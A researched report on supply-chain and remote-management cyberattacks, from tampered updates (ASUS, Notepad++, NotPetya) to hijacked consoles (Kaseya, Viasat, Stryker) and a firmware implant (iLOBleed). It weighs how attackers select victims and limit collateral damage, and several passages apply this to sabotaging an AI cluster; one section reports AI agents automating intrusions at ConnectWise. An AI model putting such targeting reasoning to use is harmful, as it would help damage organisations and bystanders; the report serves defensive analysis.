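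A more recent campaign used a similar method against diplomats in Southeast Asia. Whitsell (2025), a security engineer at Google, says the attackers hijacked their targets' web traffic to deliver a signed downloader. The malware posed as a software update, and about two dozen victims downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (2025). Google attributes the campaign to a group linked to China. Interception can be very selective, but attackers must first gain the ability to intercept each target's traffic, so they lose much of the reach that makes an update channel attractive.

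| Case | How the attackers selected victims | Who received malicious code | What they had to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS | List of hardware addresses in the tampered program | Everyone who installed the tampered updater | Each target's hardware address |
| Notepad++ | Different download address for chosen users | Chosen users | How to recognise a target's request |
| AOMEI | None at first; whoever checked during short windows | Everyone who checked during those windows | Nothing about individual victims |
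| DAEMON Tools | Information collected from infected machines | Everyone who installed the tampered versions | Little or nothing |
| Flame | Position on the victim's local network | Machines near an infected one | How to get into that network |

### The harm to everyone else

There is good evidence that selecting targets prevents a lot of direct damage. DomainTools says that the vast majority of Notepad++ users kept receiving genuine updates without incident. Tens of thousands of people ran the tampered ASUS program, but there are no confirmed reports that it damaged their computers. NotPetya, by contrast, destroyed data well beyond Ukraine.

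However, attackers may have limited their victims mainly for their own benefit. Kaspersky thought the Notepad++ attackers were selective because they did not want to lose their access.

Selection rules can also pick the wrong machine. For the shared VMware address, the ASUS attackers guarded against this by also requiring a match with the address of the computer's real network card. Kaspersky describes no such safeguard for the Huawei modem. *ShadowHammer* notes that the list did not limit the attack to 600 targets, because everyone with a certain device had the same address. Network addresses could cause similar mistakes, since a whole office or hotel may share one. Rules for sparing machines are just as crude. Kaspersky found malware in tampered video games and linked it to the ASUS attackers. The malware stopped if the computer's language was Simplified Chinese or Russian, so it would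 spare a laptop set to Simplified Chinese in Canada but infect an English-language one in Beijing.

A selection method accurate enough for espionage may be too inaccurate for sabotage, at least for a government that cares whether it harms bystanders. A spy who selects the wrong computer usually ends up with one more uninteresting machine, but a saboteur who makes the same mistake destroys a stranger's data.

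An update attack creates work for many people even if the attackers select their targets perfectly. The attackers in the ASUS case had listed around 600 addresses, but every user who installed the tampered program had their code on the computer, whether or not it had done anything. Any owner of an ASUS computer had reason to check for it. Kaspersky had to remove the program from its customers' machines, ASUS released a fixed version and a diagnostic tool, and CERT-EU urged all users to update.

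Notepad++ users faced the same problem, although most had never received a malicious file. Rapid7 advised organisations to search their records back to October 2025 and warned that a lack of alerts did not prove they were safe. Caltech's *Update Notepad* told staff to check every server and workstation they were responsible for. Hostinger found no evidence that the attackers had targeted its other customers, but still moved every website off the affected server and notified the owners.

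The AOMEI attackers made cleanup harder by restoring the original files. A user can't easily tell whether their computer checked for updates during a five-minute attack window, particularly if investigators have missed some of the windows. Google and ManageEngine advised organisations that used AOMEI's software to look for signs of compromise over the whole period from April to July. On 20 October, three months after the last confirmed window, AOMEI said that it had not yet identified or notified the infected customers. Repairing the servers did not remove the backdoor from those customers' machines.

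These attacks also give people a reason to distrust updates. After the Notepad++ attack, University of Michigan's *ITS IA Advisory* (2026) told people to download and install the new version by hand on their personal devices instead of using the program's built-in updater. This was sensible advice for one program, but if people start to avoid automatic updates in general, they will be slower to fix ordinary security flaws, which criminals exploit all the time. It is hard to measure this harm or how long it lasts, and none of the investigations tried to, so it would be wrong to claim that the harm is large.

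### What an attacker has to know

The most precise methods require the most preparation. MAC addresses do not normally travel beyond the local network, so the ASUS attackers could not simply have looked them up from abroad. Kaspersky could not establish where the list came from. The attackers may have taken the addresses from networks they had already entered, or from records of who bought which machine. The video-game malware sent each infected computer's MAC address to the attackers, which shows one way to build such a list, but the infected games date from late 2018, too late to have supplied most of the ASUS addresses.

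There is evidence that the group had access to many possible sources for its target list. *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (Schneier, 2019) notes that Kaspersky had found six other companies targeted in the same operation. A state that can draw on many earlier intrusions can make a much better target list than one starting from nothing.

An attacker trying to sabotage one AI cluster would face the same trade-off. A list of hardware addresses would identify the cluster most reliably, but the attacker would need inside information to compile it. A large cluster has thousands of network adapters, and its operator replaces faulty parts, so the attacker would also have to keep the list current. If the tampered product ran on a single server that managed the rest, one or two addresses might be enough.

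Redirecting update requests that come from the operator's network addresses would take less inside knowledge. But it would fail if the cluster got its updates from a copy on the operator's own network, because its machines would never contact the vendor's server directly. Infecting widely and choosing targets later has a related weakness, since a machine with no internet connection can't send the attackers a description of itself.

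The attackers could instead write code that checked for a feature common to AI clusters, such as a large number of accelerator chips. This would spare ordinary offices and hospitals without requiring a list of addresses. But the check would match clusters regardless of who owned them, so the attack might also damage clusters in the attackers' own country that used the same product.

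## Why did NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine?

On 27 June 2017, attackers delivered the NotPetya wiper through the updater of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. They could identify the companies that had installed their backdoor, but they sent the wiper to all of them. It then copied itself across company networks and reached organisations abroad that had never used M.E.Doc.

### Three tampered updates

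Ukrainian companies use a program called M.E.Doc to send tax information to the government. Cisco Talos, a security research team that helped the program's maker, Intellect Service, investigate the attack, estimated that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it, as did multinational firms with operations there. Intellect Service had neglected its own security. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, reports that at least one of the company's servers had not been updated since 2013.

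Between January and March 2017, the attackers had already broken into another Ukrainian software company and used its connections to enter several financial institutions, according to the Slovak security company ESET (2017). ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from that year and found a backdoor in three of them, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June.

The updates between the backdoored ones were clean, and installing one removed the backdoor. ESET suspects that this limited an earlier attack. On 18 May the attackers pushed out the XData ransomware, but M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before and most customers had probably installed it. Maschmeyer counts only 134 victims. After 22 June, the attackers therefore had good reason to act before the next clean update.

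The backdoor let the attackers identify whose computers they were on. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a registration number, much like a tax number, and the backdoor collected all the numbers stored in each copy of M.E.Doc, along with email usernames and passwords. It hid this information in the program's routine update checks, which went to the vendor's own server, so a customer watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen nothing odd. The backdoor also checked that server for instructions every two minutes, and the attackers could use it to copy files or run any program, for spying or sabotage.

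The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers alleges that they sometimes looked up these numbers on a website hosted on the M.E.Doc update server. This gave them the names of organisations that had downloaded a tampered update.

### Three hours on 27 June

Cisco Talos reconstructed the attack from the vendor's server logs. An intruder logged in that morning with an administrator's stolen password and made the update server forward its traffic to a machine in France that the attackers controlled. That machine sent out the wiper for a little over three hours, and then the intruder restored the original settings. Talos saw no newly infected organisations before or after this window. Three hours was long enough because the backdoor checked in every two minutes.

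Some accounts, including Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the attack on the shipping company Maersk, say the wiper lay dormant on customers' machines from 22 June. But the server logs and the indictment both indicate that customers received only the backdoor that day and the wiper five days later. The delay matters for judging the attackers' intentions because it gave them time to look at who had installed the backdoor before they destroyed anything.

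The malware's route into networks was also unclear at first. Two days after the attack, *Oleksandr Turchynov* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2017) described the accounting software's update system as one of several ways the malware had spread, and there were reports of infected emails. Cisco Talos later concluded that every initial installation had come through M.E.Doc. It thought the email reports probably arose because some of the first victims also had unrelated malware from emails.

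### How the wiper left Ukraine

The updater could deliver the wiper only to machines that ran M.E.Doc, which belonged mostly to Ukrainian companies and the Ukrainian branches of foreign ones. From there, the wiper spread by itself. It looked for other machines on the same network, took passwords from the infected computer's memory and used them to log in to those machines with ordinary Windows administration tools. According to *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020), it could also break in through flaws in Windows, using two NSA tools that hackers had leaked. Installing Microsoft's security fixes was therefore not enough, because a fully patched machine still accepts a valid administrator's password.

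ESET found that, from an infected computer, NotPetya spread only within local networks, unlike the WannaCry ransomware, which had attacked random internet addresses the month before. But many companies link their offices, and sometimes their business partners, through VPNs, which can put computers in different countries on one network. ESET also found that the affected companies abroad had such links to branches or partners in Ukraine.

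One infected computer was enough for the wiper to spread through Maersk, a Danish shipping company. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odessa, installed at the request of a finance executive, according to the cybersecurity firm Istari. An administrator logged in to the infected computer on 26 June, which let the wiper steal the administrator's credentials the next day. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the wiper spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with their cranes or gates. Maersk would probably have lost only one computer if the wiper had been unable to spread by itself.

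Heritage Valley, the hospital group in Pennsylvania, was further removed from Ukraine. The wiper reached its first computer through a connection to another organisation that was already infected, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. This happened just over two hours after the attackers began sending out the wiper, which then spread to the group's other machines using stolen passwords.

Cisco Talos advised companies with ties to Ukraine to put M.E.Doc and similar software on a separate network and to allow connections to it only where necessary. This separation could have confined the damage to the office that installed the malicious update, though it would not have stopped the update itself.

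### What the attack cost

The usual count of 65 countries comes from the first day, so later writers sensibly say "at least 65". The New York Times reported more than 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine and more in 64 other countries, according to Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*.

Nobody has a reliable count of the infected computers. The early Ukrainian figure looks far too low, since Maersk alone had to replace 49,000 machines worldwide. Maschmeyer's figure of 500,000 for Ukraine is one anonymous expert's estimate, based on the large companies the expert had helped to recover. Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies in the country were affected.

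The losses of large companies are better documented. A list from WIRED magazine, available on Zinio, gives approximate figures for six of them.

| Company | Business | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Construction | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | Snacks | $188 million |
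| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

Even these figures depend on which losses a company counts. Maersk's former technology chief later put the company's loss at $350 million, of which only $30 million was for recovery. The rest was presumably lost business, although Fortune (2018) had described the earlier figure of $300 million as the cost of replacing computers. The indictment says that an unnamed American drug maker, almost certainly Merck, spent more than $500 million on response and recovery. WIRED's higher figure for Merck may include lost sales.

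The estimate of $10 billion in total damage comes from a White House assessment, which WIRED reported and others have repeated. The six companies in the table account for about $2.3 billion of it, and the rest is much harder to check. The estimate is reasonable as a rough idea of the scale, but it is not a sum of documented losses.

Ukraine had most of the reported infections (about 75%), but it may not have had most of the financial losses. Maschmeyer says the attack reduced the country's GDP by about 0.5% in 2017. Ukraine's economy was worth a little over $110 billion that year, so this would be around $550 million, less than WIRED's figure for Merck alone. Maschmeyer's percentage is weakly supported, because its source is a Ukrainian news article published 11 days after the attack, when nobody could have measured the effect on the year's GDP.

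### The evidence against Russia

Within days, ESET linked the wiper to TeleBots, a group that had attacked Ukrainian banks and infrastructure the year before. The wiper searched for nearly the same file types as the group's earlier malware, and the M.E.Doc channel also appeared to have delivered one of the group's backdoors. The US Department of Justice identifies TeleBots as Unit 74455 of the GRU, though its charges remain unproven.

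Russia denied responsibility when Britain and the United States accused it in February 2018, and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected, Fortune reported. The state-owned oil company Rosneft was among the victims. The Russian infections are weak evidence of innocence, because the wiper would have spread to any company whose network was connected to an infected one. They do suggest that the attackers either misjudged how far the wiper would spread or were willing to harm companies at home.

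### A choice or an accepted risk

The attackers could have limited the first stage with little extra work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the requests that reached the server in France on 27 June included the victims' registration numbers, so the attackers could have sent the wiper only to chosen companies, as the Notepad++ attackers later did with their malicious file. Instead they sent it to every backdoored machine that checked in. They may have wanted to hit foreign firms too. Cisco Talos concluded that the targets were Ukraine and organisations that chose to do business there, and some analysts have read the attack as a warning to such organisations. But an attack through M.E.Doc would have hit the same victims even if the attackers cared only about Ukraine.

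Such a filter would not have controlled the second stage. Heritage Valley had no Ukrainian registration number, and a company's number does not show which foreign networks the company is connected to. To keep the wiper inside Ukraine, the attackers would have had to map those connections in advance or give up self-spreading and destroy far fewer machines.

There is some evidence that the attackers did not expect the wiper to spread so far. They restricted it to local networks, which makes little sense if they wanted to hit as many computers as possible worldwide. ESET thought they had underestimated its ability to spread and that it "went out of control", though this was an inference from the outcome. Their experience with XData may have misled them. XData also used stolen passwords to spread inside company networks, but it started from so few machines that it was a poor guide to what would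 happen when thousands of companies received the wiper at once.

Maschmeyer also cites a clean M.E.Doc update that surprised the attackers, and places it shortly before NotPetya. That date seems to be wrong. ESET, the source of the claim, was describing the clean update in May, which probably weakened the XData attack. The update is therefore not evidence of whether the attackers lost control in June.

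The indictment supports the other reading. It alleges that the officers designed the wiper to spread to other victims' connected networks, acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties", and celebrated after releasing it. The celebration is limited evidence for this reading, because the indictment does not state what the officers knew by then about the victims abroad.

"Accepted risk" best fits the evidence. The attackers built a wiper that would enter any machine it could reach on a company's network, and they sent it through a program that they had reason to know foreign companies used. They could have known from this that there would be many victims outside Ukraine, though they probably did not plan to disable a hospital group in Pennsylvania and may have been surprised by the scale of the damage.

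### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer uses NotPetya to support a wider argument about why covert cyber operations often disappoint the governments that order them. They depend on secretly exploiting a system that someone else built and can repair, so the attacker faces a trade-off between three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect
- intensity, which covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are
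- control over the compromised systems and over the effects.

Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, damage and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Doing more damage requires access to more machines, or more sensitive ones, which makes discovery or unintended harm more likely. More control usually requires more preparation or fewer targets. Maschmeyer tests the argument on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers.

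| Operation | Preparation time | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted election computers | Officials recovered within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to more than 225,000 customers | Companies restored power within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power in part of Kyiv | An error blocked much of the planned damage, and power returned within 75 minutes |
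| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data in at least 65 countries | Heavy collateral damage |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted about 200 targets, reversibly | No significant collateral damage |

NotPetya shows the trade-off between intensity and control. Because the wiper spread by itself, one infected computer was enough for a company to lose its whole network, but the wiper also reached organisations that the attackers had never looked at. The attackers could not have caused damage on this scale without risking that wider spread.

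The case is less convincing on speed. BadRabbit used much of the same code but needed a person to click on a fake update, and Maschmeyer argues that the attackers spent longer on it to fix NotPetya's mistakes. But by his dates, work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya, so some of the extra time can't have gone into fixing those mistakes. A filter on registration numbers also wouldn't have taken long to add, since the attackers were already collecting them.

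A deeper problem with using NotPetya as a test is that Maschmeyer counts its spread as a loss of control, which is correct only if the attackers wanted to limit it. If they were content to hit everyone connected to Ukraine, the operation was fast and intense and did roughly what they wanted, which would count against the theory. The public evidence is too weak to establish what they intended.

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey, a former White House cyber official, accepts that cyber operations involve trade-offs between speed, scale and accuracy. He argues that this does not show that covert operations are special, because open warfare involves the same trade-offs, as it did for bomber crews in the Second World War. He would also add secrecy as a fourth variable. The NotPetya attackers, for example, gave up secret access to most Ukrainian businesses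 in a single day. Cisco Talos thought, with moderate confidence, that they would not have done so unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important targets.

Healey's strongest objection is that Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach many victims through one compromise, such as SolarWinds and NotPetya, by treating each operation as a contest between one attacker and one defender. An update channel does change the trade-off, because it lets attackers reach many victims without breaking into each one separately. But it did not give NotPetya's attackers control over what happened after the wiper arrived.

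Maschmeyer and Healey also disagree about AI. Maschmeyer expected it to help attackers map networks and keep control of large operations, but also to help defenders detect attacks better. Healey replied that only a handful of organisations could afford such defences. The owners of large AI clusters probably can, but many of their suppliers may not be able to.

Maschmeyer's 2022 reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. He judges NotPetya by whether it helped Russia politically, and finds that it did not. Ukraine kept its pro-European course, and the United States imposed sanctions. That standard is too demanding for sabotage with a narrower aim. A government that only wanted to delay a rival's AI project could count destroyed machines as a success even if the rival's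 policy did not change.

Such a government would have less reason to use self-spreading code if the tampered update already reached the machines it wanted to destroy. Without that code, the attack would directly damage only customers who received the update. But if the update reached only an office computer, the attackers would need a way to reach the cluster from there. Self-spreading code might get there without their help, and could damage many other networks along the way.

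## What happens when a remote-management system is taken over?

An intruder who gets into the console of a remote-management system can do great harm with ordinary commands, because the system already has a connection to every machine it manages and permission to install programs, change settings, and restart or erase the machines. The attackers behind NotPetya, by contrast, had to give their wiper a way to spread through a company's network, because M.E.Doc might run on only one computer there, as it did at Maersk.

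Machines carry out the management server's commands because remote-management software is designed to make them do so. A technician can't visit thousands of laptops, so a small program on each one, called an agent, runs the commands instead. In a comment quoted by ZDNET, Sophos said that any machine attached to a Kaseya VSA server will carry out the server's commands "without question".

### Kaseya: through contractors to their customers

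REvil attacked on Friday 2 July 2021, at the start of a US holiday weekend. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) explains why the managed machines had so little protection against the hijacked VSA servers. Kaseya required customers to exempt the VSA agent's folders from antivirus scanning, and the ransomware arrived in one of those folders. The agent tried to switch off Microsoft's built-in protection, then ran the ransomware with full privileges.

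Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reports that the attack directly hit fewer than 60 customers, and the company's press statement gives about 50. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached 800 to 1,500 businesses through them, an average of 13 to 16 per direct victim at the low end and 25 to 30 at the high end. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'* (Gately, 2021) reports that about 35 of the 50 were managed service providers. If all the downstream businesses were clients of those 35, the average was as high as 43 per provider.

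REvil probably did not pick out the largest contractors. Kaseya had more than 35,000 customers, who together managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses, or roughly 23 to 29 each. An attacker who chose customers at random would therefore have reached about as many businesses per customer as REvil did, though the comparison is rough because some of the 35,000 may not have used VSA. Kyle Hanslovan, head of the security firm Huntress, saw no proof that the attackers knew how many businesses they were reaching, and thought they were in a race against time. But they did know something about their targets, since Sophos found that they had adjusted the attack to the size of the organisation.

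REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices and asked $70 million for a key that would unlock all of them. That number of devices is hard to believe, because a million devices across 1,500 businesses would be nearly 700 each, and Kaseya described the typical victim as a dentist's office or local restaurant with fewer than 30 employees.

Some victims were much larger, such as Coop, the Swedish chain that had to close most of its shops. The ransomware also hit 11 schools in New Zealand, according to CCDCOE's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)* (2022), an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre. Three weeks after the attack, Kaseya received a universal decryption key from an unnamed third party. If the attackers had used the same access to erase the machines instead of encrypting them, no key could have recovered the data.

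Switching off the servers stopped new jobs from going out, but it did not cancel the ones already waiting. Huntress (2021) warned that a server might still hold jobs that would encrypt more machines as soon as its owner reconnected it.

### Viasat: an operator's own management network

KA-SAT is a satellite that supplies broadband to homes and businesses in Europe and the Middle East. The American company Viasat owned it, and Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran the ground network. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of KA-SAT modems stopped working.

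At a conference in 2023, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, described the break-in, as reported in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. At about 5 p.m. on 23 February 2022, after several failed attempts, intruders logged in to the VPN of a management centre in Turin. They reached servers that showed how many modems were online and, a few hours later, a server that delivered software to the modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the main wave of failures at about 4:15 a.m. UTC the next day, roughly 12 hours after the login. The wave lasted about 45 minutes.

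According to the overview, "legitimate, targeted management commands" overwrote key data in the modems' memory. An independent researcher, Reversemode (2022), compared the memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and found the overwritten data. But the intruders seem to have brought some destructive code too. Colaluca said that the software server had let them deliver a wiper, and the announcement of Viasat's later DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*, mentions a "malicious toolkit". In 2022 Viasat had found no evidence that anyone had used its normal update process. Both accounts can be true if the intruders used the update server without following the normal procedure. They would then have reached the modems through the management network and damaged them with the wiper.

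Colaluca said that 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline, on a network with more than 100,000 customers. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, although the attack hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine. A factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks because that was often quicker for customers.

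The intruders also used thousands of modems to flood the network with traffic, which kept customers from reconnecting. When Viasat blocked the flood, the intruders attacked specific terminals. This suggests that they had particular targets, even though the first wave was indiscriminate.

In Germany, 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost their remote link. Colaluca said a large wind farm had depended on the service "unbeknownst to us". If the operator did not know this, the attackers probably didn't either.

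The damage stayed within one consumer section of KA-SAT, and the government and aviation customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. The attack still apparently served a military purpose. US and EU officials said it was meant to weaken the communications of Ukraine's government and armed forces, and a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications", according to a Reuters report listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

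The United States and European governments blamed Russia in May 2022, after the NSA had spent months on the attribution. The timing supports this, since few others had a reason to cut Ukrainian communications as the invasion began. Viasat first said the intruders got into the VPN through a misconfiguration, but Colaluca said in 2023 that the company still did not know how they got in and had considered whether an insider helped them.

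### Stryker: the erase command

Stryker, an American company with 56,000 employees, makes implants and surgical equipment. It managed its staff's devices with Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that lets administrators control laptops and phones from one web page. Administrators can also use it to erase a device remotely, for example when somebody loses a phone.

On 11 March 2026 an intruder used Intune to erase Stryker's own devices. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) confirmed this and said that the wipe had disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers, and that the intruder had deployed no malware. A week later, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected the claim about malware. Investigators had found a malicious file that the intruder used to run commands and hide activity, although the file could not spread. Stryker also said in a stock-market filing that the disruption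 had gone beyond its Microsoft systems. Even so, the wipe itself used a command that Intune already offered.

The number of erased devices is less certain. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, MedTech Dive reported. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) gives a total of nearly 80,000 devices, citing an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. This source said the intruder took over an administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest level of access, and erased the devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC.

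Handala, the group that claimed the attack, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and shut offices in 79 countries. Krebs on Security (2026) noted that Stryker's website listed employees in only 61. The claim would also mean about 3.6 devices per employee, compared with 1.4 for the lower total. The lower total fits Lobo's figure if phones and virtual servers made up the other half. It is the better estimate, though it rests on one anonymous source. *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence*, published by The Record, repeated the 200,000 figure as fact without giving a source.

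Handala presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. The Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website on which Handala claimed the attack. This allegation, made in a warrant application, is about who claimed the attack, not who sent the commands. The security company Palo Alto Networks also links Handala to the ministry, and Stryker staff told an Irish newspaper that the group's logo had appeared on their login pages.

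The erase command applied to the devices on Stryker's management list, which included devices the company did not own. An employee told the same newspaper that people with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost the contents of those phones too. Stryker's medical products ran on separate systems and kept working.

The attack still affected hospitals. Prosecutors said that some in Maryland disconnected from Stryker as a precaution, and that clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions when a communication system became unavailable. Stryker reported that some patients' operations were postponed because custom implants did not arrive. Lobo said that the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat.

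| Case | Way in | Direct damage | Time taken | Harm further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya | Flaws in customers' VSA servers | 800 to 1,500 businesses | An afternoon | Shoppers and schoolchildren |
| Viasat | Login to the operator's management network | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | About 45 minutes for the main wave | 5,800 wind turbines |
| Stryker | An administrator's account (reported) | 40,000 laptops (company); nearly 80,000 devices (reported) | 3 hours (reported) | Hospitals and patients |

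### ConnectWise: a backup service with keys to its customers

In October 2026, intruders used ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, to get into its customers' cloud accounts. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office suite, and customers give it standing permission to enter their accounts. The intruders stole the service's credentials and entered the accounts as the backup application, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

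The intruders used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in with little human help. It reached the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Microsoft did not say how many of these organisations the intruders compromised, so the figure does not measure the damage. In some accounts, the agents also changed credentials and administrators' roles.

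Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group the company considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft matched internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. The match is reasonable evidence that the same people ran both operations, but it does not show who employs them.

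Microsoft says that the group usually steals data, and there are no reports that it destroyed any here. But an intruder who controls administrators' roles may be able to erase devices as well as read files. At Stryker, one administrator account was reportedly enough to erase nearly 80,000 devices. Greig reports that in several cases Storm-0940 gained privileged access in less than three hours, so AI agents could make it easier to attack many organisations this way at once.

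### How this differs from a tampered update

Taking over a management system can require much less preparation than tampering with an update. The SolarWinds intruders spent about 14 months in the company's network before the first tampered release. At Viasat, the mass failure came only 12 hours after the recorded login. But those 12 hours don't include any earlier preparation, and Colaluca said that some of the attack showed a deep understanding of the network, which must have taken time to acquire. Stryker has not said how long its intruder was inside. LevelBlue's *Epic Fury Update* describes earlier operations in which one Iranian team gained access, quietly kept it for a long time, and then handed it to the team behind Handala. If that happened at Stryker, the three hours of erasing came after a much longer intrusion.

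An attacker who takes over a remote-management system can also act faster than one who tampers with updates. A management command goes out to every connected machine at once, whereas customers install updates when it suits them, and SolarWinds distributed its tampered versions over several months. NotPetya was as fast only because the attackers had already used M.E.Doc's updates to install a backdoor, which in effect gave them their own management system.

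Security products have little to detect before the erasing starts. LevelBlue points out that an erase command is a legitimate function, so most tools that look for malicious code will miss it. (LevelBlue also says that Handala used a separate wiper, which Stryker has not confirmed.) The number of erasures, however, is unusual. A large company might erase a few lost phones in a day, but 80,000 devices in three hours is more than 400 a minute. An alarm for this would be easy to set, though thousands of devices might be erased before anyone responded.

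Everybody notices once the damage starts, so an attacker who causes damage gives up the access. This kind of attack therefore suits a saboteur better than a spy who hopes to keep access for years.

The direct damage is easier to confine than NotPetya's was, because the commands go only to machines the system manages. The number of bystanders affected depends on whose system it is. Stryker's console covered one company and some of its employees' phones. A contractor's console covers dozens of unrelated businesses, and Viasat's covered households across Europe. A government that wanted to damage one AI company and few others would therefore do best to take over the company's own console. It would still have little control over the harm to those who depend on the machines, like the hospitals in Maryland.

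### Making one account less powerful

A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone erases devices or makes other high-impact changes. It also recommended phishing-resistant logins, and roles that limit what each administrator can do and to which devices.

Two-person approval is a good defence against a single stolen account, provided that the thief can't use it to create a second administrator account and approve their own requests. The intruder at Stryker reportedly created a new administrator account. CISA advises requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles in Intune as well as for erasures, but a company would also have to protect the accounts that can appoint administrators across all its Microsoft services. Approval also takes time, so a company that has to install an urgent security fix on thousands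 of servers may be tempted to make exceptions.

Limiting which devices each administrator controls would reduce the damage even if the approval rule failed. If ten administrators each managed a different tenth of a company's devices, an attacker who stole one of their accounts could erase only that tenth.

None of these rules would have stopped REvil, which bypassed VSA's login and so didn't need an administrator's account. The better defence was to stop exempting the management agent from antivirus checks. Sophos says that several antivirus products could recognise the ransomware, and that its own protection against file encryption worked even in the exempted folders.

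Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure after the attack. Colaluca thought a little more basic security could probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the attack, in which the intruders mostly used tools already there.

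## What can an implant in a server's management controller do?

An implant in a server's management controller can survive the owner erasing the server's disks and reinstalling everything, which would remove most malware, because the controller is a separate computer with its own storage. In the best-documented case, iLOBleed, attackers used such an implant to wipe servers in Iran, and set it to wipe them again after their owners had repaired them.

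### A second computer inside the server

A management controller has its own processor, memory and operating system, and often its own network port. HD Moore explains in his 2026 conference talk *Lights Out* that the controller starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the server's own software runs, and stops only when someone cuts the power.

An administrator can use the controller to restart a server, open its console, install firmware, or start the server from a boot disk supplied over the network. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* traces the technology to the late 1990s, when on-call engineers were tired of dealing with crashed servers in the middle of the night. The controller's ordinary functions may be enough for a saboteur, who could restart a server from their own disk and erase its drives without knowing any password for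 its operating system.

Some controllers can also read the server's working memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019 researchers used an HPE controller to recover NotPetya's encryption keys from a locked server. An intruder could search memory for other secrets in the same way.

An implant in the controller's storage survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks. New controller firmware should overwrite it, but the controller usually installs the firmware itself and reports which version it is running, so the implant can interfere with both steps. Antivirus programs on the server don't detect any of this. The controller's traffic still has to cross a network that the owner can watch, so Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, exaggerates in *A Historic First* when it describes network monitoring as unable to detect a compromised controller.

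### iLOBleed

On 28 December 2021, Amnpardaz, a Tehran antivirus company, reported finding an implant in the firmware of HPE's Integrated Lights-Out 4 (iLO 4) controllers. The company had investigated several attacks on Iranian organisations since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021). The attackers disguised the implant as one of the firmware's own modules. The implant also altered some of the genuine modules, IT World Canada reported.

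When Amnpardaz found the implant, the attackers had set it to erase the server's disks at intervals. An administrator who reinstalled the operating system after the first wipe would later lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers were trying to cover their tracks, and called it "a blatant mistake" to use such costly malware for destruction, since wiping disks draws attention. But repeated wiping does exploit the implant's main advantage, which is that it survives a reinstall.

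The attackers also put a lot of work into faking firmware upgrades. If an administrator tried to install a new version, the implant blocked it but displayed the usual success messages and wrote the usual log entries. It took the new version number from the upgrade and showed it in the right places, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*. An administrator who followed HPE's advice would have believed the controller was up to date.

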